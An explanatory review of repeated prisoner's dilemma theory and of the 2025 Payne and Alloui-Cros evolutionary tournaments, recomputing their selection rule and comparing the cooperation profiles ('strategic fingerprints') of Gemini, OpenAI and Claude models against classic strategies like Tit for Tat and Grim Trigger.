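# Strategic fingerprints of AI model families in evolutionary prisoner's dilemma tournaments

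## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and the shadow of the future

The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game that economists, biologists and political scientists use to study cooperation between self-interested parties. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) describes tournaments of the repeated game in which language models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic played against well-known computer strategies. The paper reports that each company's models had a recognisable way of playing, which it calls a "strategic fingerprint". Google's Gemini was reportedly ruthless, OpenAI's models highly cooperative and Anthropic's Claude the most forgiving. A move that looks ruthless in a long match may be the best reply in a short one, so judging the claim requires some knowledge of what the game rewards.

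### A single round

Each player chooses to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without knowing the other's choice. Payne and Alloui-Cros used the standard points, shown here for the player whose moves are in the rows.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3 (reward, R) | 0 (sucker's payoff, S) |
| **Player defects** | 5 (temptation, T) | 1 (punishment, P) |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 points instead of 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 instead of 0. Defection therefore strictly dominates cooperation, meaning that it scores higher whatever the other player does. Two players who both reason this way get 1 point each, although they could have had 3. Mutual defection is also the only Nash equilibrium of the single round, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone. Taking turns exploiting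 each other averages 2.5 points a round, which is still less than the 3 from mutual cooperation.

The game goes back to early 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in succession. The colleagues did not defect in every round. John Nash, commenting on a draft of the report, objected that a hundred rounds between the same two people is a different game from a single round, so the result had no bearing on what is rational in a single round. He also observed that a match with no fixed end amounts to one with a constant chance of ending after each round, a device experimenters now use routinely.

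### A chance of ending after every round

Let p be the termination probability, the chance that a match ends after any given round. The first round is always played, the second is played with probability 1 − p, the third with probability (1 − p)², and so on. The expected length of the match is the sum of these probabilities, which is 1/p rounds.

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran tournaments at p = 10%, 25% and 75%, which gives average match lengths of 10, 4 and 1.33 rounds. They also stopped every match at 30 rounds, which lowers the first average to about 9.6 and barely changes the other two. They report averages of 9, 3 and 1.3, but the first two appear to leave out the opening round. Match lengths vary widely. At p = 10%, one match in ten ends after a single round and about one in twenty reaches the cap.

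The "shadow of the future" is the weight that these possible later rounds have on the present choice. To see how much weight cooperation needs, suppose the other player follows Grim Trigger, which cooperates until its opponent defects once and then defects for the rest of the match. A player who always cooperates expects 3 points a round for 1/p rounds. A player who defects at once gets 5 points now and 1 point in each later round, of which (1 − p)/p are to be expected. Cooperation is at least as good when

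3/p ≥ 5 + (1 − p)/p, which reduces to p ≤ 1/2.

Grim Trigger can sustain steady mutual cooperation between two players only if the continuation probability 1 − p is at least (T − R)/(T − P), which is 2/4 here. Below that threshold no other strategy can sustain it either, because Grim Trigger is the harshest punishment the game allows.

Tit for Tat, which opens with C and then copies the other player's last move, punishes more mildly and needs a longer shadow. A player can defect once against it, cooperate through one round of retaliation, and return to mutual cooperation. The defection gains 2 points now (5 instead of 3) and loses 3 points in the next round (0 instead of 3), if there is one. For Tit for Tat to be an equilibrium against itself, 1 − p must be at least (T − R)/(R − S) = 2/3. The table gives the expected points per match of three ways of playing against Tit for Tat, without a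 cap.

| Termination probability | Expected rounds | Always cooperate | Always defect | Alternate D and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 30 | 14 | 26.3 |
| 25% | 4 | 12 | 8 | 11.4 |
| 75% | 1.33 | 4 | 5.3 | 5.3 |

Continuation probabilities of 0.9 and 0.75 are above both thresholds, and 0.25 is below both. At 0.75 (p = 25%), steady cooperation beats alternating between defection and cooperation by only about half a point in a match worth 12 points, so an occasional defection lowers a player's score very little. At 0.25 (p = 75%), a player scores more by defecting, even against an opponent who is certain to retaliate.

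Clearing a threshold makes cooperation possible, but two players who both expect defection have no reason to cooperate at any value of p. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, a survey of laboratory experiments, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) therefore also calculate how confident a player must be that the opponent will cooperate. If the opponent follows either Grim Trigger or constant defection, then with the payoffs above, cooperating is the better choice at p = 25% when the chance of facing Grim Trigger exceeds 1 in 5. At p = 10%, the chance only has to exceed 1 in 17. The longer a match is expected to last, the less confidence a player needs to open with C.

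### A known last round

This reasoning depends on neither player knowing which round will be the last. If both know the match has exactly ten rounds, both defect in round ten because there is no future to protect. Nothing that happens in round nine can then change round ten, so both defect in round nine too, and so on back to the first round. This argument, called backward induction, leads to defection in every round, however long the match. A random ending blocks its first step. In strict theory, a 30-round cap would bring the argument back if the players knew about the cap.

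The argument rests on demanding assumptions. Each player must keep expecting the other to defect next, even after a long run of mutual cooperation, and a slight suspicion that the opponent is not strictly rational can make early cooperation worthwhile. Still, people do cooperate less when they know which round is the last. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), Dal Bó compared matches of exactly four rounds with matches of random length that averaged four. In the fourth round, students cooperated 11% of the time when they knew it was the last and 35% of the time when it might not be. In the first round, cooperation was already lower in the fixed-length matches, at 35% against 46%.

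Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, told five models that a match would last exactly ten rounds. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 cooperated in every round, including the tenth, where defection earns a higher payoff whatever the opponent does. GPT-5 defected only in the tenth round. A model's cooperation is therefore weak evidence that it is taking future rounds into account, since four of the five cooperated when none remained.

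### Axelrod's tournaments and what "evolutionary" adds

The political scientist Robert Axelrod began the custom of testing strategies by tournament around 1980, when he invited people to submit computer programs for the repeated game. Each program played every other program, a copy of itself, and a program that moved at random. Anatol Rapoport's entry, Tit for Tat, won the first tournament against 13 other entries and then a second with 63 entries. Axelrod credited its success to five properties: it never defected first, it retaliated, it forgave, it did not try to outscore its opponent, and it was simple.

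Axelrod's second tournament had the same payoffs as the 2025 tournaments but a much longer shadow of the future. He announced a termination probability of 0.346% per round, for an expected 289 rounds, but drew five match lengths in advance that averaged 151. Tit for Tat's reputation comes from matches about fifteen times as long as those in the longest setting of the 2025 tournaments.

Tit for Tat's victory also depended partly on the programs it faced. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the surviving code and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for Tat won 63% of the runs, and a more elaborate relative by Otto Borufsen won 31%. The programs cooperated in 75% of all moves, partly because many entrants knew the first tournament's result and wrote programs that would cooperate with Tit for Tat. When Knight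 and colleagues gave each move a 1% chance of flipping by accident, Borufsen's program overtook Tit for Tat. When they enlarged the field to 272 strategies, automatically trained programs took most of the top places, and no entry from Axelrod's original field finished higher than sixteenth.

In an evolutionary tournament, strategies with higher scores receive more copies in the next phase and those with lower scores receive fewer, so a strategy's prospects depend on which others have survived. The arithmetic from the previous pages still applies. In a population of only Tit for Tat and constant defectors, Tit for Tat outscores the defectors at p = 10% once it makes up more than about 6% of the population. At p = 25% it needs more than 20%, and at p = 75% the defectors win whatever the mixture. Payne and Alloui-Cros used a rule of this general type, so a model's survival in their tournaments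 depended on which strategies it faced as well as on how it played.

### The classic strategies in four numbers

Several classic strategies are memory-one, meaning that they depend only on the previous round. A memory-one strategy consists of an opening move and four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of that round. These outcomes, with the player's own move written first, are CC (both cooperated), CD (only the player cooperated), DC (only the other player cooperated) and DD (both defected). All four strategies below open with C. The last column gives the smallest continuation probability at which two copies of a strategy form an equilibrium with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0.

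| Strategy | CC | CD | DC | DD | Continuation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Grim Trigger | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Win-Stay, Lose-Shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Forgiver | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Win-Stay, Lose-Shift repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and switches after 1 or 0. Forgiver defects after being exploited and cooperates after everything else. Values can also fall between 0 and 1. The version of Generous Tit for Tat that Payne and Alloui-Cros entered forgives one defection in ten, so it is written (1, 0.1, 1, 0.1).

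All four strategies in the table respond the same way to CC and CD. They differ in how they behave after cooperation breaks down. If one of two Tit for Tat players defects by accident, they retaliate in turn, alternating between CD and DC until the match ends. After the same mistake, two Grim Trigger players never cooperate again, while two Win-Stay, Lose-Shift players both defect in the next round and return to mutual cooperation in the one after. Forgiver does no better than Tit for Tat here, because the two strategies differ only after DD, which never occurs while the players are alternating retaliations.

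The two entries of 1 in the last column come from a weakness that these strategies share. Against either of them, a constant defector collects 5, then 1, then 5 again, averaging 3 points a round, the same as mutual cooperation. Since the 5 comes first, any chance that the match will end makes constant defection the better choice. At p = 10%, the constant defector expects 31.1 points and the cooperator 30. Pal and colleagues likewise find that Forgiver stops being an equilibrium once the termination probability rises above zero. So cooperation is sustainable at p = 10% among players who punish as firmly as Tit for Tat or Grim Trigger, but a more lenient player can lose points to a constant defector even in long matches.

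### How people respond to the shadow

Dal Bó's 2005 experiment, in which 390 students played for money, also varied the probability that a game would continue after each round. Once the students had some practice, they cooperated in about 9% of moves in single-round games, 27% when the continuation probability was one half and 37% when it was three quarters. Dal Bó used two payoff tables, chosen so that mutual cooperation was an equilibrium under only one of them when the probability was one half. Both players cooperated in 19% of the rounds under that table and 3% under the other.

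The survey by Dal Bó and Fréchette pools 15 papers on repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments, with 2,415 participants, and its main lesson is that the continuation probability matters more as people gain experience. In people's first match, it makes little difference to their opening move. By the seventh match, they open with C 49% of the time where mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium and 14% of the time where it cannot. Even where it can, the rates vary greatly between experiments, and in many of them most people defect.

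Their fitted equations can be used to estimate what people would do under the conditions of the 2025 tournaments. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the predicted share of first-time players who open with C is 58% at p = 10%, 56% at p = 25% and 47% at p = 75%. By the fifteenth match, these shares are 75%, 64% and 23%. A player who cooperates at p = 75% is therefore acting like nearly half of human beginners, most of whom stop cooperating with practice. The estimate for p = 75% is the least certain, because none of the pooled experiments used a continuation probability between zero and one half.

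## How the 2025 tournaments were run and who survived

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran seven tournaments of five phases each. In each phase, every player played one match against every other player, and the scores determined how many copies of each strategy entered the next phase. Six of the tournaments had 24 players, made up of two copies each of ten classic strategies and two AI models.

### The classic strategies

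Four of the ten classic strategies are Tit for Tat, Generous Tit for Tat, Grim Trigger and Win-Stay, Lose-Shift. The other six play as follows.

| Strategy | Opening | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious Tit for Tat | D | Copies the other player's last move |
| Gradual | C | Answers the other player's first defection with one defection, the second with two, and so on, then cooperates twice |
| Prober | C, D, C | Plays Tit for Tat if the other player cooperated in rounds two and three; otherwise defects for the rest of the match |
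| Alternator | C | Alternates between D and C |
| Random | C or D, with equal chance | The same |
| Bayesian | Not specified | Plays the best reply to the strategy the other player is most likely using |

Bayesian assigns probabilities to only four possible opponent strategies, Tit for Tat, Grim Trigger, constant cooperation and constant defection, and updates them after every move using Bayes' theorem. Prober defects in round two to test its opponent, which backfires against any strategy that retaliates. Tit for Tat fails the test by copying that defection in round three, and both players soon settle into mutual defection.

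Five of the ten strategies (Tit for Tat, Generous Tit for Tat, Grim Trigger, Win-Stay/Lose-Shift and Gradual) never defect first. Any two of them cooperate for the whole match and earn 3 points each per round.

With 24 players, a phase consists of 24 × 23 / 2 = 276 matches. The two copies of a strategy make 46 match appearances in total, or about 440 moves at p = 10%, 184 at p = 25% and 61 at p = 75%. A strategy's average score in a phase therefore depends much more on luck when matches are short.

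### The prompt

For each move, an AI model received a new prompt containing the rules and payoffs, the termination probability, the history of moves in the current match, and the goal of maximising total score. It had to write its reasoning and then a single letter, C or D.

Payne and Alloui-Cros describe the history as complete in one place and as limited to 20 moves in another. The difference affects only matches longer than 20 rounds, which make up about one in eight matches at p = 10% and almost none at the other settings.

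The reported prompt contents do not include the opponent's identity, the 30-round cap or the selection rule. A model therefore had to infer its opponent's strategy from the moves and could not reason backwards from a known last round. It also had no memory of earlier matches, so what happened in one phase could not change its play in the next. Selection changed how many copies of a model took part and which opponents they met, but not the model itself.

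The goal stated in the prompt also differed slightly from what selection rewarded. A player following the prompt would count only its own points, but the selection rule compared each strategy with the average, so a player also benefited when its rivals scored badly.

All models received identically worded prompts, but their settings differed. The sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, was 0.7 for Claude and the newer OpenAI model and Google's default for Gemini.

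### Seven tournaments and five models

Payne and Alloui-Cros call the older pair of models "basic" and the newer pair "advanced".

| Tournament | p | AI models | Moves by AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic models | 10% | gpt-3.5-turbo, gemini-1.5-flash | 4,229 |
| Basic models | 25% | gpt-3.5-turbo, gemini-1.5-flash | 1,800 |
| Advanced models | 10% | gpt-4o-mini, gemini-2.5-flash | 5,290 |
| Advanced models | 25% | gpt-4o-mini, gemini-2.5-flash | 1,729 |
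| Advanced models | 75% | gpt-4o-mini, gemini-2.5-flash | 1,572 |
| Advanced models with mutation | 10% | gpt-4o-mini, gemini-2.5-flash | 4,974 |
| Three-company tournament | 10% | gpt-4o-mini, gemini-2.5-flash, claude-3-haiku | 12,355 |

In the mutation run, the experimenters put a Random player back into the population in each phase. The three-company tournament had 20 players: four copies each of the three AI models, a Bayesian strategy and Random. Claude played only in this tournament, so all the paper's results for Claude come from one run at p = 10%.

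The Decoder's *Researchers reveal that AI models have distinct strategic fingerprints* pointed out that all five "advanced" models were fairly small and some were already old, and that stronger models might play differently. The Claude model's full name includes the date 7 March 2024, while Gemini 2.5 Flash came out in 2025, so a difference between companies in the last tournament is also a difference between model generations.

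### From scores to copies

A strategy's fitness F is the total score of all its copies in a phase divided by their total number of moves. The mean fitness counts each strategy once, however many copies it has. If a strategy has N copies, its provisional number for the next phase is

N′ = N × (F / mean F)².

Squaring makes differences larger, so a strategy scoring 20% above the mean grows by 44%. Payne and Alloui-Cros then round N′ to the nearest whole number, and a strategy below 0.5 dies out. If the rounded numbers total more than 24, they remove copies one at a time from the lowest-scoring strategy that still has any. If the total is below 24, they add copies of the highest-scoring strategy.

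A strategy with two copies keeps two if N′ lies between 1.5 and 2.5. This requires (F / mean F)² to be between 0.75 and 1.25, so its fitness must be between about 0.87 and 1.12 times the mean. If the mean is 2.7 points a move, any score from about 2.34 to 3.02 leaves the strategy with two copies. Unbroken mutual cooperation scores 3, so in a field this cooperative it would not earn a third copy by the formula alone.

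The range narrows as a strategy gains copies.

| Copies | Number stays the same if F / mean F is between |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 and 1.22 |
| 2 | 0.87 and 1.12 |
| 4 | 0.94 and 1.06 |
| 8 | 0.97 and 1.03 |
| 16 | 0.98 and 1.02 |

Small advantages do not build up under this rule because copy numbers are rounded after each phase. A strategy that starts with two copies and scores 10% above the mean in every phase gets 2 × 1.21 = 2.42 copies, which rounds back to 2 each time. Without rounding, it would have 4.3 copies after four such steps. A strategy that also starts with two copies but always scores 10% below the mean would shrink to 0.9 copies without rounding, but with rounding it keeps both.

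The size correction works the other way and can turn a tiny lead in score into a large gain in copies. After the first phase of the advanced 10% run, Alternator and Suspicious Tit for Tat each lost a copy and Bayesian went from two copies to four. For the formula alone to give Bayesian four copies, its score would have had to be 32% above the mean, or about 3.6 points a move if the mean was 2.7, which is hard to reach against opponents who retaliate. More likely, the two losses left the population at 22 and both vacant places went to Bayesian as the top scorer, which would have happened however small its lead was.

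### Survivors at 10% and 25%

The next table gives the number of copies that entered the fifth phase in each of the six 24-player tournaments.

| Strategy | Basic 10% | Basic 25% | Advanced 10% | Advanced 25% | Advanced 75% | Mutation 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 16 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Bayesian | 3 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Tit for Tat | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
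| Generous Tit for Tat | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Grim Trigger | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Win-Stay, Lose-Shift | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Gradual | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Suspicious Tit for Tat | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Prober | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternator | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Random | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

In the advanced 25% run, the population never changed. Any strategy outside the range from 0.87 to 1.12 would have changed the counts, so all twelve must have stayed inside it at all four selection steps. Gemini came fourth with 2.718 points a move and OpenAI's model eighth with 2.657, so five of the twelve strategies scored within 0.061 points of one another. Matches that average four rounds leave little room for scores to differ.

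Payne and Alloui-Cros interpret this stability as an "Equilibrium Sweet Spot", where the chance of a match ending is high enough to punish naive strategies but low enough for cooperation to last. However, Random and Alternator also kept both copies, and since neither responds to its opponent, rounding explains their survival better than an equilibrium does.

The population in the basic 25% run changed only once, when Prober lost a copy and Tit for Tat gained one. Payne and Alloui-Cros write that the basic OpenAI model's population declined in this run because the model was too cooperative, but their population table shows two copies of it in every phase.

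Populations changed more at p = 10%, where matches are long enough for scores to separate. Random, Alternator and Prober declined in all three 24-player runs. Grim Trigger and Win-Stay, Lose-Shift gained the most with the basic models, and Bayesian did with the advanced ones. The AI models mostly kept their two copies. Only the advanced OpenAI model, with three copies, and Gemini in the mutation run finished with more.

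The paper's text and tables also disagree about the mutation run. The text says Gemini finished with four copies, twice as many as OpenAI's model, while the table shows three. The table is probably right, since a fourth Gemini copy would bring the total to 25. The text also says that the more deterministic reciprocators died out, but in the table Tit for Tat, Grim Trigger, Gradual and Win-Stay, Lose-Shift all survive, and the only reciprocator to disappear is Suspicious Tit for Tat.

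AI models made 15 entries across the seven tournaments, and 14 of those entries still had copies in the fifth phase. Payne and Alloui-Cros cite this as evidence that the models are highly competitive, but the models were rarely in danger of elimination. A strategy with two copies loses one under the formula only if it scores more than 13% below the mean, and loses the other only if it then scores more than 29% below. The AI models ranked between fourth and ninth of twelve on average score in the six larger tournaments. OpenAI's models survived all of those tournaments except the 75% run, as did Tit for Tat, Generous Tit for Tat, Grim Trigger, Gradual, Bayesian and Win-Stay, Lose-Shift.

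The advanced models scored higher than the basic ones. At p = 10%, Gemini's average rose from 2.543 to 2.793 and that of OpenAI's model from 2.669 to 2.803. Each moved up only one place in the ranking, though, so the rest of the field must have scored higher too. Two players that cooperate more raise the scores of everyone who cooperates with them.

### The 75% run

Only two strategies survived the 75% run.

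| Phase | Gemini | Suspicious Tit for Tat | OpenAI | Tit for Tat | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 4 | 17 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 16 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three quarters of these matches end after one round, so the opening move decides most of the score. Gemini almost always defected, while OpenAI's model almost always cooperated. The OpenAI model died out at the same selection step as Tit for Tat and Generous Tit for Tat, which also open by cooperating. Suspicious Tit for Tat, a fixed rule that opens by defecting and ignores the termination probability, did about as well as Gemini for the first three phases.

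The size correction shaped the rest of the result. Gradual disappeared after the first phase while Tit for Tat and Grim Trigger kept both copies, although all three choose the same moves in the first two rounds and only one match in sixteen reaches a third. Under the formula, Gradual would have lost both copies at once only if it scored below half the mean, which is unlikely. The published counts fit the rule if Gemini and Suspicious Tit for Tat each earned four copies and the other ten strategies kept two each. That would total 28 copies, four too many, so the correction would remove both copies of the two lowest scorers, Gradual and Prober.

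Something similar happened between the third and fourth phases, when Gemini went from 8 copies to 17 and Suspicious Tit for Tat stayed at 7. For the formula alone to produce this gap, Gemini would have had to outscore Suspicious Tit for Tat by almost 40%, though both open with D nearly every time. If both grew and the total overshot 24, the surplus copies would have come from whichever scored slightly less. Gemini clearly did well in the 75% run, but its lead over Suspicious Tit for Tat is weak evidence of which played better.

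Over the whole run, Gemini averaged 2.207 points a move and OpenAI's model 2.171, which ranked them fourth and seventh. The averages are close because they cover different periods. OpenAI's model played only in the first two phases, when most opponents still opened by cooperating. Gemini's average also includes the last two phases, when nearly every move was a defection and earned 1 point. Selection depended on scores within each phase, and Gemini was far ahead in the early phases.

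### The three-company tournament

| Phase | Gemini | Bayesian | Claude | OpenAI | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 and 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 and 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that Claude outperformed OpenAI's model, and that Gemini and Bayesian did best. But OpenAI's model had more copies than Claude in the second and third phases. The final order comes from a single selection step, when OpenAI's model fell from five copies to three.

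To lose two of its five copies by the formula alone, the model would have had to score at least 16% below the mean, which is unlikely in a tournament where all three AI models cooperated in more than 92% of their moves. The size correction is a simpler explanation. Random, with one copy left, counted as much towards the mean as any other strategy and pulled it down. Suppose the other four strategies all scored about 7% above the mean and Random 28% below it. Rounding would then give Claude 5 copies, Gemini, Bayesian and OpenAI's model 6 each, and Random 1, for a total of 24, which is four too many. Removing Random's one copy and three from the next-lowest scorer would leave 6, 6, 5, 3 and 0, which matches the published result.

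If this reconstruction is right, OpenAI's model ended with half as many copies as Gemini because it came last among four nearly equal players, and the size of the gap made no difference. The tournament is therefore weak evidence for ranking the three companies' models, though it does show that all three could keep up with Bayesian in a highly cooperative field.

### Survival as evidence of skill

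Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament once. Match lengths, the Random player's moves and the models' moves all vary by chance, so one run is not enough to tell how much chance affected the result.

Payne and Alloui-Cros's data contain one accidental repetition. The advanced 10% run and the mutation run began with the same 24 players and the same termination probability. After the first phase, the advanced 10% run had four copies of Bayesian and two of Gemini, while the mutation run had two of Bayesian and three of Gemini. Mutation can add only a Random player, so it cannot explain Gemini's extra copy. They attribute Gemini's better result in the mutation run to its ability to adapt to a noisy environment. But Gemini gained its third copy at the first selection step, before the conditions of the two runs had begun to differ, and never gained another.

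Other researchers have found large differences between repeated runs. Vallinder and Hughes (*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, 2024) studied a game in which players decide how much of their resources to give to others, who receive double the amount. In each generation, the better-scoring half of 12 players survived, and new players wrote their strategies after reading those of the survivors. They ran five societies for each model. Three of the five Claude 3.5 Sonnet societies developed strong cooperation and two did not, so a researcher who ran only one could have reported either result as typical of Claude.

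In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which they turned into computer programs. They then simulated evolution in populations of 12, replacing one player at a time with a copy of another, with higher scorers more likely to be copied, until only one of the three types remained. They ran the simulation 100 times for each condition.

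In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the procedure with newer models and 500 runs per condition. When each move had a 10% chance of being flipped, cooperative strategies took over about 6 percentage points less often for Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 13 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The difference between the two models was not statistically significant after Zúñiga Bolívar accounted for sampling error in the earlier study.

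Results also depend on the mix of competing strategies. Using the same ChatGPT-4o strategies in both cases, Willis and colleagues found that aggressive ones took over in 14% of runs when the three types started in equal numbers and in 66% when eight of the 12 players were aggressive at the start. Knight and colleagues saw a similar dependence when they added strategies to Axelrod's second tournament. Tit for Tat won 85% of the tournaments when they added one strategy, trying 209 candidates in turn, and 61% when they added three. In a post about their work, they call it a mistake to generalise from Axelrod's tournament, since any tournament includes only a tiny part of the possible strategies.

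The mix of opponents in the 2025 tournaments favored cooperators. Half of the classic strategies never defect first, and none defects in every round. If most opponents had always defected, a model that cooperates readily would have done much worse, even in long matches.

These problems do not affect all the results equally. The collapse of cooperation in the 75% run would very probably happen again, because most matches at that setting last a single round, where defection always scores higher. The AI models probably also play long matches better than Random does, since they outlasted it at p = 10% in both runs without mutation and in the three-company tournament. But the differences between Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's models at p = 10% amount to one to three copies in single runs, and could easily change in a rerun.

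### Earlier studies of language models in repeated games

Payne and Alloui-Cros describe theirs as the first evolutionary prisoner's dilemma tournament with both classic strategies and current language models. The claim is true if it refers to models that choose each move as they play. Willis and colleagues published evolutionary simulations earlier, in January 2025, but their models wrote complete strategies in advance. They also tested these strategies against 11 human-written rules in a separate tournament, repeated 200 times without evolutionary selection.

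Akata, Schulz and colleagues had already studied move-by-move play, without the evolutionary element, in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, submitted to a journal in December 2023 and published in 2025. GPT-4 and other models played games that they knew would last ten rounds. After an opponent defected once, GPT-4 never cooperated again, even though the opponent cooperated in every later round. It became more forgiving when the prompt mentioned that the other player could make mistakes.

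In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had three models play 100-round games, each repeated 100 times, against opponents that cooperated at random with a set probability. They also checked that the models understood the prompt by asking them about the rules, past moves and current scores. Payne and Alloui-Cros describe no such check. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were forgiving as long as the opponent defected less than 30% of the time, while Llama 3 exploited any opponent that did not always cooperate. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had thus already shown opposite tendencies toward forgiveness, though in different games and against different opponents.

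## How a playing style is read from the record of moves

Scores and survival do little to separate the three companies' models at p = 10%, so the claim that each has its own style rests mainly on how the models responded to particular situations. Payne and Alloui-Cros measure these responses with the strategic fingerprint, which records how often a player cooperates after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round.

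### Counting responses

The calculation sorts every decision a player made after the first round of a match by the outcome of the previous round. For each of the four outcomes, it divides the number of times the player then cooperated by the number of times the player faced that outcome. The value for CD, for example, is the share of times a player cooperated again after it had cooperated and the other player had defected.

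Here is an invented ten-round match between a model and Alternator, with the model's move first in each outcome.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | C | C | D | D | C | C | D | C | D | D |
| Alternator | C | D | C | D | C | D | C | D | C | D |
| Outcome | CC | CD | DC | DD | CC | CD | DC | CD | DC | DD |

The model's nine decisions in rounds 2 to 10 sort as follows.

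| Previous outcome | Rounds that followed it | Model's moves | Share of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 2, 6 | C, C | 2/2 = 1 |
| CD | 3, 7, 9 | D, D, D | 0/3 = 0 |
| DC | 4, 8, 10 | D, C, D | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| DD | 5 | C | 1/1 = 1 |

The fingerprint is (1, 0, 0.33, 1). It is close to Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, which would have made the same move in every round except round 8. The calculation leaves out the opening move, and the final 1 is based on a single decision.

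Payne and Alloui-Cros apply this count to all of a model's matches in a tournament together. Each model therefore has one fingerprint per tournament, which combines its responses to every opponent it met across the five phases.

### The fingerprints at p = 10%

The table gives the fingerprints from the three tournaments at p = 10% that used the newer models.

| Tournament | Player | CC | CD | DC | DD |
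|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced models | Gemini | 0.992 | 0.034 | 0.202 | 0.083 |
| Advanced models | OpenAI | 0.992 | 0.155 | 0.333 | 0.089 |
| With mutation | Gemini | 0.991 | 0.110 | 0.188 | 0.065 |
| With mutation | OpenAI | 0.993 | 0.234 | 0.451 | 0.116 |
| Three-company | Gemini | 0.992 | 0.091 | 0.159 | 0.151 |
| Three-company | OpenAI | 0.996 | 0.473 | 0.323 | 0.163 |
| Three-company | Claude | 0.987 | 0.626 | 0.647 | 0.397 |
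| Three-company | Bayesian | 0.996 | 0.036 | 0.480 | 0.035 |

The first column hardly distinguishes the players, because every model cooperated at least 98.7% of the time after a round of mutual cooperation. The differences in style therefore come from the small share of rounds that follow a defection.

Payne and Alloui-Cros call Gemini "ruthless" because of its low values in the other three columns. In the advanced 10% run, Gemini cooperated about once in 29 times after being exploited, and it went back to cooperating one time in five after exploiting the other player. But at p = 10% Gemini broke up cooperative relationships no more often than OpenAI's model did. Both defected after 0.8% of mutually cooperative rounds.

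OpenAI's model was labelled "cooperative" partly because it cooperated more often than Gemini after CD and DC, and partly because its overall cooperation rate was higher than Gemini's in all seven tournaments. The gap was small in the advanced 10% run, at 87.6% against 85.2%. OpenAI's model still defected more than five times in six after its opponent exploited it (CD), and two times in three after it exploited its opponent (DC).

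Payne and Alloui-Cros call Claude the most forgiving model because it had the highest rates of cooperation both after being exploited (CD), at 62.6%, and after exploiting the other player (DC), at 64.7%. Cooperating after CD forgives the other player's defection, while cooperating after DC makes up for one's own, which they elsewhere call being "apologetic". Claude's overall cooperation rate was still almost the same as that of OpenAI's model in the same tournament (95.8% against 95.7%) because few rounds contained a defection.

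The two tendencies do not always go together. Like Gemini, Bayesian almost never cooperated after being exploited, but it returned to cooperation about half the time after exploiting the other player.

### Comparing the profiles with classic strategies

The classic strategies can also be written as four numbers, so a simple way to compare one with a model is to add up the gaps between their corresponding numbers. A total of 0 would be an exact match, and 4 would be the greatest possible distance.

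| Profile | Grim Trigger | Generous Tit for Tat | Tit for Tat | Win-Stay, Lose-Shift | Forgiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, advanced | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1.16 | 1.76 |
| OpenAI, advanced | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 1.41 | 1.74 |
| OpenAI, mutation | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 1.58 | 1.67 |
| Gemini, three-company | 0.41 | 0.91 | 1.09 | 1.11 | 1.79 |
| OpenAI, three-company | 0.96 | 1.12 | 1.32 | 1.64 | 1.99 |
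| Claude, three-company | 1.68 | 1.19 | 1.39 | 1.89 | 1.60 |

In the advanced 10% run, Gemini and the OpenAI model were both closest to Grim Trigger. Each cooperated until a player defected, and then mostly defected. Gemini followed this pattern more strictly, so the "ruthless" and "cooperative" models differed in degree.

Claude was not close to any of the five strategies. A player that chose at random, cooperating with probability 0.5 after every outcome, would be nearer to Claude (a distance of 0.86), even though Claude almost always cooperated after mutual cooperation (CC). Once cooperation had broken down, Claude's moves were only moderately predictable from the previous round.

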